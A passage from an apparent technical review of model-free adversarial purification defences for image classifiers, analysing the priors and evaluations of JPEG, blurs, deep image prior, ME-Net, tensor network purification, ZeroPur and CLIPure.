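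The tuning entries cover very different amounts of information. Liu and colleagues searched for a separate pair of loss weights for each of five combinations of dataset and classifier, and one of the weights varied by a factor of about 67. Such a search compares accuracies, so it needs labelled images from each new task. Lin and colleagues chose their settings after initial experiments and then kept them for the classification results on all three datasets. This is still tuning, but it gives the purifier less information about each dataset.

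ZeroPur is not attack-agnostic, because it needs an estimate of the attack's size, but a rough upper estimate is enough. Liu and colleagues cap the purifier's changes at 1.25 times the attacker's budget. Against an attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 34.71% with a cap of half the budget, 70.27% with a cap equal to it and 65.96% with a cap of twice the budget. An installer therefore loses far less accuracy by guessing too high than by guessing too low.

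An untrained network uses very little external information, but it depends heavily on when it is stopped. According to *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy* (2022), it reconstructs an image's main outlines first and its fine detail, including the perturbation, later. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior*, write that the practicality of the approach for image restoration in general depends on stopping at the right moment. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, showed that a nearly optimal stopping point can be found from two copies of the damaged image with independent noise, but a purifier normally receives only one copy. If developers choose the stopping point that gives the best accuracy on attacked images, the method uses labels and knowledge of the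 attack, even though it has never learned from an image collection.

### Hard cases

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A table of 64 numbers sets how coarsely to round each strength. The example tables published with the JPEG standard came from experiments on what human viewers notice, so strictly speaking they are external information. But they describe human eyesight, not a particular image collection or attack, and they stay the same for every dataset. JPEG is therefore model-free and attack-agnostic, with a small external component. If a developer adjusted the table until a classifier did well on attacked photographs, the 64 numbers would also contain information about the photographs, their labels and the attack.

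Suppose a developer trains a network to remove noise from photographs, finds the 5 by 5 averaging filter that best approximates it, and deletes the network, leaving only the filter's 25 numbers. The filter is model-free, and it is training-free for anyone who installs it. But it still contains external information, because training on different photographs would have produced different numbers.

Another developer could write down the same 25 numbers by hand as an ordinary blur. The two filters would have identical outputs and robust accuracy, so nobody could tell from the code which one came from data. But how the first developer chose the filter affects how far to trust the accuracy figure. If they picked it because it did well on the test images, it may do worse on new ones.

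The third case is a purifier with no weights in front of a robust classifier. Lin and colleagues tested their tensor-network purifier with a robust classifier whose training included 20 million synthetic images, which means images made by a generator. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| System | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Purifier with an ordinary classifier | 55.27% |
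| Robust classifier alone | 67.73% |
| Purifier with the robust classifier | 72.85% |

The purifier is model-free in both systems that include it. But the system that reached 72.85% also depends on a generator, labelled images and the attack used in adversarial training. The purifier added only 5.12 points to what the robust classifier achieved alone. Lin and colleagues disclose the synthetic images but list the combined system as using no "extra data", because they reserve that term for one particular dataset. It is clearer to call only the purifier "model-free" and to list the dependencies of the purifier and classifier together.

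### Whether "model-free" still means anything

Even if every purifier has a prior, the term "model-free" can still be meaningful, because priors differ in ways that matter in practice. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes purification in general as introducing "additional prior information".

One difference between these defences is where their prior comes from, which determines who can use them. A company may hold a face-recognition model but have no right to the photographs it was trained on. It could install JPEG compression or download a generator, but it could not build a quilting database from those photographs.

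JPEG's prior, a preference for coarse content, applies to images of any class, but a generator's prior can be specific to the classes it was trained on. Lin and colleagues argue that a generator trained on CIFAR-10 tends to turn CIFAR-100 images into images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

Some priors are much easier to inspect than others. An engineer can predict which patterns JPEG will weaken by reading its rounding table, but can't make such predictions by reading a generator's millions of weights. A prior without a generator can still be hard to understand. An untrained network's structure is fully specified in its code, yet Ulyanov and colleagues had to run experiments to find out how well that structure captures natural images.

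The amount of external information varies most of all. A filter of 25 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, holds at most 800 bits. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019) replaces the prediction for an input with a weighted combination of the predictions for its closest matches among about 50 billion web images. That defence is model-free because it uses no generator, and it can even count as data-free if it does not need the classifier's training images. A model-free defence can therefore still use any amount of information from other sources.

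## Filters, untrained networks and tensor networks as priors

Some purifiers learn nothing from other images. Their priors come from a developer's assumptions about photographs, usually that they are simple. "Simple" can mean smooth, quick for an untrained network to produce, or describable with few numbers. Tensor network purification (TNP), the 2025 method of Lin and colleagues, combines several of these assumptions. Such a prior removes a perturbation only if the perturbation is less simple than the image's content.

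### Hand-built filters

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The assumption is that neighbouring pixels show the same thing, so a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel cancels out. Liu and colleagues describe this geometrically, supposing that natural images form a thin surface within the space of all possible images and that an attack pushes an image off it. Their analysis shows that a simple blur can bring the image closer to the surface again.

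Blurring also softens real edges. A bilateral filter reduces this softening by giving less weight to neighbouring pixels of a different colour. *Fragile by Design* (2025) describes it as smoothing fine adversarial noise while preserving important structures. Using this filter adds the assumption that real edges are stronger than adversarial ones.

JPEG compression assumes that the perturbation is fine detail. According to *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy*, larger perturbations can spread into the coarse patterns that JPEG keeps. In its ImageNet tests, accuracy with JPEG fell from 74% to 14% as the budget of one gradient attack rose from 2/255 to 16/255. Against another attack, accuracy did not fall steadily (56% at the smallest budget and 63% at the largest), so size alone does not determine how coarse a perturbation is.

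Guo and colleagues tested JPEG in 2017 alongside other simple transformations. One transformation stored each colour value in 3 bits, assuming that small colour differences carry no content. Three bits leave eight levels, about 36 steps apart. If colour values are evenly spread, a shift of eight steps disappears for about 78% of them, but the other 22% cross a rounding boundary and jump a whole level. Since 22% of 36 is about eight, the average shift is unchanged.

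Another transformation used total variation, the smoothness measure from the two-pixel example. It discarded half the pixels at random and looked for the smoothest image consistent with the rest. Guo and colleagues reasoned that this would remove perturbations because these tend to be small and localised. With this method, an ordinary ImageNet classifier correctly labelled 30–40% of attacked images, compared with 76% of unattacked images without a purifier.

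The attackers in that test did not know about the purifier. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attacked total-variation minimisation on CIFAR-10 with BPDA, which takes the purifier into account, and accuracy was 0.4%. The smoothness assumption still held for photographs, but the attacker had searched for perturbations that survive smoothing.

### Untrained networks

The deep image prior uses the structure of a neural network in place of a smoothness penalty. Ulyanov and colleagues feed a fixed array of random numbers z into a network h with random starting weights θ, then adjust the weights until the output matches the damaged image:

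minimise over θ: ‖h_θ(z) − x′‖².

The default untrained network has about two million weights, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the network can eventually reproduce almost any image, including the perturbation. It is useful as a prior because of the order in which it reproduces parts of the image.

Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the network to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell much faster for the original and noisy photographs than for the shuffled pixels and pure noise. In another test, they fitted the network to a picture with blocky JPEG artefacts. After 2,400 steps, the output showed the picture without most of the artefacts, but after 50,000 steps the artefacts had returned.

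A purifier built this way has to stop after the image content has appeared but before the perturbation does. The interval between the two may be short, because adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also occur in clean photographs, and the network may reproduce those patterns sooner than it would reproduce pure noise. Developers have to supply a stopping rule, which also adds information.

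The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps. The grading-strategy defence stops after 400 steps on ImageNet photographs, which suits only certain networks, image sizes and perturbations. It also estimates how noisy each image is, sends images above a threshold of 2.13 through the untrained network, and applies JPEG compression and a mirror flip to the rest. The developers set the threshold by comparing accuracies on attacked versions of 500 images, which required labels and examples of attacks.

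DIPDefend, a defence from 2020, chooses a stopping point for each image. According to Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, it assumes that the network's output approaches the input quickly while the network is reproducing content, and more slowly once only the perturbation is left. DIPDefend looks for this turning point in a smoothed curve of the similarity between output and input. Ding and colleagues object that an attack may change an image just enough to alter its label, in which case the curve has no clear turning point and the purifier can stop too late.

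Their own method consults the protected classifier:

1. Run the fitting process to the end, and have the classifier label 200 of the intermediate images.
2. Find places where the label changes from one image to the next. Ignore the first 50 steps and any image that is too unlike the input.
3. At each change, mix the two images until the classifier rates both labels equally. Call the result b.
4. Move b away from the input by half the distance between them, which gives b + 0.5 × (b − x′).
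5. Average up to fifteen such images and classify the result.

Step 4 relies on the assumption that a late change of label means the perturbation has come back. But on an unattacked image, the label may change because a detail the classifier needs has only just appeared. Moving away from the input then leads towards the wrong label. The similarity threshold in step 2 has to exclude such cases, so it is part of the prior too.

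Ding and colleagues compared the two defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker used PGD with a budget of 8/255 and did not know about the purifier:

| System | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 92.9% | 0% |
| DIPDefend | 83.2% | 73.6% |
| Ding and colleagues' method | 85.6% | 83.1% |

The classifier's decisions therefore added useful information, at least against this attacker. Another test used an attacker who knew about the purifier. At the larger perturbation budgets, the method stayed about ten points ahead of DIPDefend, but the attack ran for only 15 steps. It also used BPDA, which treated the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, a crude approximation for a purifier that runs for 1,000 steps.

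The design of the untrained network also affects accuracy. When Ding and colleagues tried three network sizes and five fitting lengths, accuracy against the same kind of attack ranged from 67% to 79%. The medium-sized network did best at 750 and 1,000 steps, and they used 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

### Low rank as a definition of simplicity

A grid of pixel values has rank r if every row is a weighted sum of the same r basic rows. A picture of vertical stripes has rank 1, because all its rows are the same. A 32 by 32 channel with rank 5 can be stored as five basic rows of 32 values and five weights for each of its 32 rows, which makes 320 numbers instead of 1,024.

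ME-Net, a defence by Yang and colleagues, assumes that clean images have low rank and perturbations do not. It deletes pixels at random to break up the perturbation, then fills the gaps with a low-rank reconstruction. In support of this assumption, Yang and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five components capture 90% of the image's energy (the sum of its squared pixel values).

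The 90% criterion is too loose to separate content from a perturbation. Suppose the pixel values of an image have a root mean square of 0.5. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 then has about 0.4% of the image's energy. An image can count as low-rank even if the part left out has 10% of its energy, about 25 times as much as the perturbation, and some of that part may be detail that the classifier needs.

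ME-Net compensates by training the classifier on reconstructed images, so the system uses labelled data even though the purifier is model-free. It had 40.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 1,000 steps of BPDA-based PGD at 8/255. Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net, one of which targeted the image's main low-rank structure. Accuracy under these attacks was 41.5% and 64.9%. An attack tailored to a defence should lower accuracy at least as much as a general one, so these results suggest weak attacks rather than a strong defence. Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented ME-Net and twelve other defences.

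The low-rank assumption fits some image collections better than others. Combined with adversarial training, ME-Net improved on adversarial training alone by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 23 points on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger gain on SVHN to the especially low rank of its images.

Tensors extend the idea from grids to tables with more than two indices. *Robust Vision-Language Models via Tensor Decomposition* (Patel, Allie and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier defence, TensorShield, that filters images with low-rank tensor decompositions. The paper's own method instead compresses the internal features of CLIP, a network that matches images to text. Under a ten-step attack, CLIP with no defence ranked the right match first in 7.5% of searches of the Flickr30K photo collection. Compressing five layers raised this to 19.8%.

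Patel and colleagues also varied the rank while compressing only one layer. The share of correct first matches was 10.7% at the best low ranks, between 8 and 32, and 7.6% at the highest ranks, almost the same as with no defence. They attribute this to high-rank reconstructions keeping the perturbation along with the content. The rank therefore plays the same role as the stopping point of an untrained network.

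### How tensor network purification works

TNP fits a low-rank tensor to each image separately. It builds on PuTT, a method for compressing images from coarse to fine. In the classification experiments of Lin and colleagues, it proceeds as follows:

1. Enlarge the image to 256 by 256 pixels.
2. Replace each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average, which gives an image of 128 by 128.
3. Fit a quantised tensor train to this smaller image by gradient descent.
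4. Enlarge the fitted image to 256 by 256 by linear interpolation.
5. Fit a quantised tensor train at full size, with an objective meant to keep the perturbation out.

The first step keeps small images from shrinking too far. Without it, reducing a CIFAR-10 image by a factor of eight would leave only 4 by 4 pixels.

A quantised tensor train describes the position of a pixel by repeated division. Divide a 256 by 256 colour channel into four quadrants, divide each quadrant into four, and continue. After eight divisions every part is a single pixel, so a sequence of eight choices among four quadrants identifies any pixel. The channel becomes a table with eight indices, called an eighth-order tensor, with 4⁸ = 65,536 entries. The tensor train stores four small matrices for each division, one per quadrant, and multiplies eight of them to obtain a pixel value:

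value = G₁[i₁] × G₂[i₂] × … × G₈[i₈].

Here i₁ to i₈ are the quadrant choices. The first matrix has a single row and the last has a single column, so the product is one number. The ranks are the dimensions at which neighbouring matrices meet. If no rank may exceed 16, the storage is:

| Division | Size of each matrix | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 × 16 | 256 |
| 3 to 6 | 16 × 16 | 4,096 |
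| 7 | 16 × 4 | 256 |
| 8 | 4 × 1 | 16 |
| Total | | 4,640 |

That is about one fourteenth of the original 65,536. The saving comes from shared patterns. After three divisions, the channel consists of 64 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, and a rank of 16 at that point means every block is a mixture of the same 16 patterns. This assumes that different parts of an image resemble each other.

For CIFAR-10, however, the saving is misleading, because a channel has only 1,024 values before enlargement, fewer than the 4,640 numbers in the tensor train. If the enlargement repeats each pixel in an 8 by 8 square, each of the 64 blocks covers 4 by 4 original pixels, and 16 patterns, one per pixel, can reproduce any block exactly. The same holds at the other divisions, so a tensor train with ranks up to 16 could store the attacked image exactly, including the perturbation. Smoother enlargement changes the calculation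 somewhat, but removing a perturbation from a small image still requires lower ranks, incomplete fitting or a different objective.

### An objective meant to leave the perturbation out

To avoid restoring the perturbation, Lin and colleagues replace PuTT's objective, a close match to the input, with two terms. Write x_d for the attacked image at the current resolution, y for its reconstruction, and P(y_{d−1}) for the enlarged reconstruction from the coarser level. The two terms are:

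‖x_d − (y + δ*)‖ and ‖P(y_{d−1}) − y‖.

The method uses an inner maximisation to search for δ*, the change with ‖δ*‖ < η that makes y + δ* least similar to x_d. It measures similarity with SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure in a way meant to reflect human perception. The outer step then adjusts y so that y + δ* matches the input. This is intended to keep y a small distance from the attacked image instead of copying it.

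It is doubtful that this first term can do the job alone. Consider a simplified version in which both steps use ordinary straight-line distance. For any y, the worst δ points directly away from the input and adds η to the distance:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ η of ‖x_d − y − δ‖ = ‖x_d − y‖ + η.

This is smallest when y = x_d, so the best reconstruction is still an exact copy of the attacked image, and nothing in the simplified version moves y towards the clean image. The real method may behave differently because it uses SSIM to choose δ and stops after a limited number of steps.

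Lin and colleagues acknowledge that δ* is not the true perturbation and that the first term may not lead to a clean image. The second term therefore draws y towards the enlarged coarse reconstruction, which they expect to be cleaner. They report that without this term, the reconstruction is more likely to fail badly. If the coarse reconstruction still contains the perturbation, the second term draws y towards the perturbation too.

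### Does averaging turn a perturbation into noise?

The expectation that the coarse image is cleaner rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent random values is approximately Gaussian, whatever their individual distributions. Lin and colleagues argue that average pooling should therefore turn an unknown perturbation into roughly Gaussian noise, which their method can handle because it fits by squared error.

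Suppose an attack moves each pixel up or down by eight steps at random. The average change over four pixels is then −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8, with probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. This distribution is already roughly bell-shaped, and the typical size of the change has halved from eight to four.

The calculation depends on independence. If the perturbation has standard deviation s and each pair of pixels has correlation ρ, the average over n pixels has variance

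s² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging four pixels only reduces a perturbation of eight steps to 6.3 steps. Averaging any number of equally correlated pixels cannot bring it below 5.7. If the perturbation shifts all the pixels together, averaging does not reduce it.

An attacker chooses the perturbation for its effect on the classifier, so its values at neighbouring pixels need not be independent. An attacker who knows about the pooling has a reason to change neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so that the changes survive averaging. Versions of the central limit theorem exist for weakly dependent values, but such a perturbation may not satisfy their conditions.

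As one of two pieces of evidence, Lin and colleagues plotted the values of adversarial perturbations from ten images and found that the distribution looked more Gaussian after each round of downsampling. But a histogram does not record where the values are in the image. Rearranging a perturbation's pixels can destroy its effect on the classifier without changing its histogram, so a Gaussian histogram does not show that a perturbation is harmless.

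The other test compared average pooling with skipping pixels. It added four kinds of random noise to one large photograph and ran PuTT 100 times. Average pooling gave better results for every kind except Gaussian noise, where skipping pixels was better. This supports the argument for random noise, but the test included no adversarial perturbations.

The settings for CIFAR-10 weaken the argument further. Enlarging the image from 32 to 256 pixels turns each original pixel into an area of about 8 by 8. The method then halves the resolution only once, so each block of four pixels it averages comes from a single original pixel or its closest neighbours. If the enlargement repeats pixels, the four values are identical and averaging does nothing. To average four different original pixels, the method would have to shrink the image to 16 by 16. On ImageNet images, which start at 224 by 224, each average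 covers about three original pixels. The central limit theorem has little effect with so few pixels, so TNP's robustness probably comes from elsewhere, such as the limited detail in the tensor train.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Lin and colleagues tested TNP and several alternatives on 512 CIFAR-10 images with an ordinary classifier. The attack was AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Purifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
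|---|---|---|
| None | 94.73% | 0.00% |
| Tensor ring | 94.34% | 0.98% |
| Masked autoencoder | 88.28% | 1.56% |
| Tensor train | 87.30% | 36.13% |
| Deep image prior | 90.43% | 38.28% |
| PuTT | 80.86% | 44.14% |
| Quantised tensor ring | 83.40% | 49.41% |
| Quantised tensor train | 84.57% | 51.56% |
| TNP | 82.23% | 55.27% |

A tensor ring is a tensor train whose two ends are joined. In this test it reproduced clean images almost exactly and gave almost no protection.

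TNP builds on PuTT, and its new objective raised robust accuracy by 11 points over PuTT's. But a plain quantised tensor train, fitted without the coarse-to-fine procedure, had robust accuracy seven points higher than PuTT's. TNP's robust accuracy is only 3.7 points higher than the plain tensor train's, which is weak evidence of an improvement from 512 images, and its standard accuracy is 2.3 points lower. The tensor format alone therefore provides most of TNP's robustness with this classifier.

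Lin and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.06 decibels between clean images and their TNP reconstructions. This corresponds to a typical change of about nine steps per colour value, slightly more than the eight steps allowed to the attacker. The reconstructions of a clean image and of its attacked version differ by about 2.4 steps, so TNP shrinks the perturbation without removing it. For the plain quantised tensor train, the difference is about 2.6 steps.

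Changing an image a lot is not enough to protect it. The masked autoencoder altered clean images by about 11.5 steps, more than TNP did, but had 1.56% robust accuracy. Lin and colleagues observe that such networks also restore the adversarial noise.

Using the robust classifier trained with synthetic images raises TNP's robust accuracy to 72.85%. Standard accuracy is 91.99%, compared with 92.16% for that classifier alone. TNP lowers standard accuracy by 12.5 points with the ordinary classifier but only 0.2 points with the robust one. A likely reason is that the robust classifier depends less on the fine detail that TNP removes.

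The third result, that TNP's robust accuracy depends as much on the classifier as on the purifier, is harder to explain. With ResNet-50, another ordinary classifier, TNP had 88.3% standard and 73.2% robust accuracy against the same kind of attack. Its robust accuracy was 18 points higher than with the ordinary classifier in the table, a WideResNet-28-10, and about the same as with the robust classifier. The diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues had almost the same robust accuracy with both ordinary classifiers, 70.0% and 70.64%. Lin and colleagues attribute TNP's lower robust accuracy with the WideResNet to that classifier overfitting CIFAR-10's limited training data, but the attack may instead have worked less well on the system with ResNet-50.

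All these figures come from the developers' own tests. They report the attack budgets and, for a separate PGD test, 200 steps with 20 random draws each, but they do not explain how the attack computed gradients through the purifier, which is itself a long optimisation. The attack could have backpropagated through every fitting step, used BPDA or targeted the classifier alone, and these options differ greatly in strength. Purifying one image takes about 12 seconds, so the PGD test would need nearly 14 hours per image if it ran the full purifier one image at a time.

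The results for the simpler methods are another reason for caution. A plain quantised tensor train kept 51.56% with an ordinary classifier, although nothing in it was designed to resist attacks. Total-variation minimisation kept 0.4% when Yang and colleagues attacked through it. Low tensor rank may be a much better prior than smoothness, or the attack on the tensor methods may have been much weaker. Testing the tensor methods with an attack that has a documented way of passing gradients through the fitting process would settle which explanation is right. Lin and colleagues argue that TNP gives attackers no fixed model to exploit because it builds a new representation for each input, but it uses the same procedure to build each one.

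### The priors in TNP

TNP has no learned weights, but almost every step contains an assumption:

| Part of TNP | Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement and interpolation | Colours change gradually between pixels | Sharp edges and lettering |
| Average pooling | Positive and negative changes cancel out | Perturbations that move whole areas in one direction |
| Limited tensor rank | Parts of an image share a few patterns | Images with many unrelated textures |
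| Squared error | What remains of the perturbation resembles Gaussian noise | Perturbations with a regular structure |
| Inner maximisation | The perturbation is no larger than η, and SSIM is a good measure of similarity | Larger changes, or classifiers that use details SSIM barely registers |
| Link to the coarse reconstruction | Coarse structure is cleaner than fine detail | Coarse perturbations, or labels that depend on fine detail |

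The bound η is 0.1 in the classification experiments. If it limits each colour value separately, it allows changes of about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, three times the attacker's ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10. On that reading, the bound is still an assumption about the size of the attack, though a loose one.

A developer could make most of the choices in the table without looking at a dataset. External information enters through the tuned settings and through the pooling step, which Lin and colleagues supported by examining real adversarial perturbations.

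## The protected classifier and its labelled data as a prior

A classifier trained on labelled photographs contains a lot of information about what photographs contain. A purifier can use this information without a generator, by changing the input and measuring how the classifier's internal features respond. Such a purifier is model-free in the narrow sense, but its prior is much richer than smoothness or low rank. The drawback is that the prior comes from the same network the attacker is trying to fool.

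ZeroPur, the purifier by Liu and colleagues, relies on the protected classifier for everything except its settings and a blur.

### How ZeroPur works

A classifier first turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and then uses the embedding to pick a label. Liu and colleagues observed that blurring an attacked image moves its embedding roughly back towards that of the original. The blurred image lacks detail that the classifier needs, so ZeroPur uses it only as a guide.

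The first stage, Guided Shift, works as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to the input.
2. Make a blurred copy of the current image.
3. Compute the embeddings of the current image and the blurred copy.
4. Change every colour value by a small fixed step, up or down, so that the two embeddings point in more similar directions.
5. Cut back any change that exceeds the purifier's own limit, and return to step 2. Stop after ten rounds.

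The result, x_g, has an embedding closer to that of a clean image, but the process also damages images that nobody attacked. The second stage, Adaptive Projection, therefore goes back to the input x′ and uses x_g only to set a direction. Write f_l(x) for the classifier's features at layer l. Over 50 steps, the purifier adjusts an image x_p, which starts as a copy of x′, to maximise

λ₁ × average over layers of { [f_l(x_p) − f_l(x′)] · [f_l(x_g) − f_l(x′)] } − λ₂ × ‖φ(x_p) − φ(x′)‖.

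The product in the first term grows as the features of x_p move in the direction that Guided Shift found, and they may move further than Guided Shift moved them. The second term penalises changes in appearance, using an adaptation of LPIPS, a measure meant to approximate human judgements of similarity. Liu and colleagues compute φ from the protected classifier's own activations, so "appearance" here means the classifier's representation of the image, which may differ from what a person sees.

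The penalty is meant to protect clean images. ZeroPur cannot detect whether an input was attacked, so a single pair of weights, λ₁ and λ₂, has to make the first term dominate on attacked images and the second on clean ones. Whether such a pair exists for a given classifier has to be tested, and ZeroPur looked for one by trial.

### Was the attack computed through the blur?

Liu and colleagues report the following accuracies under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) and 4/255 for ImageNet (ResNet-50):

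| Purifier | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 76.35% | 29.93% | 71.29% | 60.35% |
| Guided Shift alone | 49.56% | 58.82% | 63.38% | 65.72% |
| ZeroPur, both stages | 92.56% | 69.62% | 71.88% | 67.09% |

The ImageNet figure for plain blur is surprisingly high, only 6.7 points below ZeroPur's. It is about 19 points above the 40.93% listed for the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues, and about 20 points above the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same comparison.

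Liu and colleagues do not state whether AutoAttack computed its gradients through the blur, and it very probably did not. The gradient of a Gaussian blur is exact and easy to compute, so a blur followed by an ordinary ResNet-50 can be attacked as a single network with one extra layer. Ordinary networks have roughly 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget. If an extra averaging layer could raise that to 60%, there would be little need for adversarial training.

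In the Guided Shift row, robust accuracy is higher than standard accuracy on both datasets, by nine points on CIFAR-10. True robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the attack budget allows the attacker to leave the image unchanged. The figures make sense only if the attacker prepared the images against the classifier alone and the testers purified them afterwards. On that reading, ZeroPur's 69.62% and 67.09% also measure accuracy against an attacker who does not know about the purifier.

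To test ZeroPur against an attacker who does know about the defence, Liu and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 40% with ResNet-18 and 34% with WideResNet-28-10. It hardly changed between 10 and 40 attack steps. The attack may have converged, or its gradients may have pointed the wrong way. ZeroPur takes 60 gradient steps through the classifier, so the identity function is a crude approximation of it. *FlowPure* treats BPDA as the weaker kind of adaptive attack. Under an attack with more exact gradients, none of the purifiers in its comparison kept more than 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10. ZeroPur's 40% is therefore best read as an upper bound on its robust accuracy, which might be a good deal lower under a better attack.

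Liu and colleagues also designed an attack that tries both to fool the classifier and to make the image's embedding match that of its blurred copy, so that Guided Shift has no direction to follow. The more weight they gave to matching the embeddings, the less often the attack fooled the unprotected classifier, and they concluded that it isn't worthwhile for an attacker to take the defence into account. But an attacker facing ZeroPur doesn't need to fool the unprotected classifier. Only the output f(g(x′)) matters, and this attack never optimises it. In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues do concede that ZeroPur is less effective against strong adaptive attacks, and they suggest that the lack of an external model may be the reason.

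### Information from the classifier's training

The best evidence of where ZeroPur's information sits comes from changing the classifier and leaving the purifier alone. Liu and colleagues trained the same WideResNet in three ways. One version saw the CIFAR-10 images as they are. Another saw randomly cropped and flipped copies, which is common practice. The last also saw copies with altered colours, including greyscale and partly inverted ones. With the same Gaussian blur in ZeroPur each time, the results were:

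| Classifier training | Standard accuracy, no purifier | Standard accuracy, ZeroPur | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.34% | 91.14% | 27.97% |
| Crops and flips | 93.83% | 91.81% | 68.60% |
| Crops, flips and colour changes | 91.10% | 85.02% | 82.76% |

The three classifiers' accuracies on ordinary images are within three points of each other, but ZeroPur's robust accuracy triples from the first classifier to the last. The results for ResNet-18 are almost the same (26.20%, 69.62% and 83.84%). The purifier's code did not change, so the difference must come from what the classifier learned.

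Training a network on an altered photograph with its original label teaches it that the alteration doesn't matter. A developer who chooses greyscale and colour shifts is therefore adding knowledge about photographs through the labels. Liu and colleagues found that heavily augmented classifiers classified blurred images better, even though none of the alterations was a blur, and this makes the blurred copy a better guide.

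But more augmentation can also lower robust accuracy. With a small median filter in place of the Gaussian blur, ResNet-18 had 59% robust accuracy after training on unaltered images, 72% after training with crops and flips, and 61% when colour changes were added to the crops and flips. The purifier and the classifier's training have to suit each other, and finding a good match requires testing on labelled images and against attacks.

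Colour changes also help under BPDA, where they raise robust accuracy from 34% to 69% with the WideResNet and from 40% to 70% with ResNet-18. This is some evidence that the benefit is real. However, the WideResNet trained on unaltered images kept about 50% robust accuracy under BPDA, well above the version trained with crops and flips. Liu and colleagues used the median filter for that classifier, so the comparison changes both the augmentation and the filter.

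### CLIPure and its correction

CLIP, a network that matches images to text, learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet, with the captions taking the place of labels. It classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. In *CLIPure* (ICLR 2025), Zhang, Bi and colleagues proposed purifying the photograph's embedding instead of its pixels.

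The method has two variants. CLIPure-Cos measures how natural an image is by the similarity between the image's embedding and that of the phrase "a photo of a.", with no class name. It then adjusts the image's embedding over ten steps to raise that similarity. CLIPure-Diff instead measures naturalness with the diffusion model that the image generator DALL·E 2 uses to produce image embeddings from text. Only CLIPure-Cos is model-free. Zhang and colleagues presented it as the first purifier that does not rely on a generative model, although Guo and colleagues had tested JPEG and total variation as defences in 2017.

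In the original results on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255, CLIPure-Cos had 91.1% robust accuracy and CLIPure-Diff 88.0%, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier purifier in the comparison. CLIPure-Cos took only 1.14 times as long as CLIP alone. *MANI-Pure* (2025) lists CLIPure among its baselines on CIFAR-10, with no accuracy below 83%.

Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix to the current version of the paper that the attack was broken. Every purification step follows a gradient, so an attack through the purifier has to differentiate that gradient a second time. The software does this only if an option is turned on, and they had left that option off. The attack therefore received no usable information about how the purifier would react to a change in the image. They now cite an earlier result as a warning sign. On a dataset of car photographs, CLIPure-Diff had done slightly better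 at 4/255 than at 2/255, which they had attributed to the randomness of the method.

A new test gives a very different picture of CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Attack | CLIPure-Cos | CLIPure-Diff |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with the gradient error | 91.1% | 88.0% |
| Square Attack, a black-box attack | 3.7% | 74.6% |

The second row is from the appendix, which gives 3.3% for CLIPure-Cos in its text but 3.7% in its table. CLIP without a purifier kept 4.1% against the Square Attack, so CLIPure-Cos gave no protection.

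Whether CLIPure-Diff remains robust after the correction depends on the attack. The Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring the output closer to an error. Against it, CLIPure-Diff averaged 59.89% accuracy over thirteen datasets, compared with 3.61% for plain CLIP, and the appendix presents this as a new state of the art. But the same appendix reports 0.1% under BPDA and states that both variants are vulnerable to attackers who know the whole system. The Square Attack result may also overstate the defence's robustness, because CLIPure-Diff draws fresh noise on every run, which makes it harder to tell which changes to the image helped the attack.

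The appendix also compares CLIPure-Diff with two versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial examples, and reports that these versions are nearly defenceless. The comparison looks faulty because both versions have exactly the same standard accuracy as CLIPure-Cos on all thirteen datasets. On CIFAR-10 that accuracy is 95.51%, but the two versions scored 77.7% and 79.6% in the paper's earlier tests. Zhang and colleagues probably ran ordinary CLIP in both cases by mistake.

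A little algebra explains why CLIPure-Cos could not have worked. Let a be the image's embedding and b that of the blank phrase, both scaled to length 1, and let c = a · b be their cosine similarity. The gradient of the similarity with respect to a is

b − c × a.

Each step therefore adds only multiples of a and b, and after any number of steps the embedding has the form p × a + q × b. If t is the embedding of a class description, the score for that class is proportional to

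p (a · t) + q (b · t).

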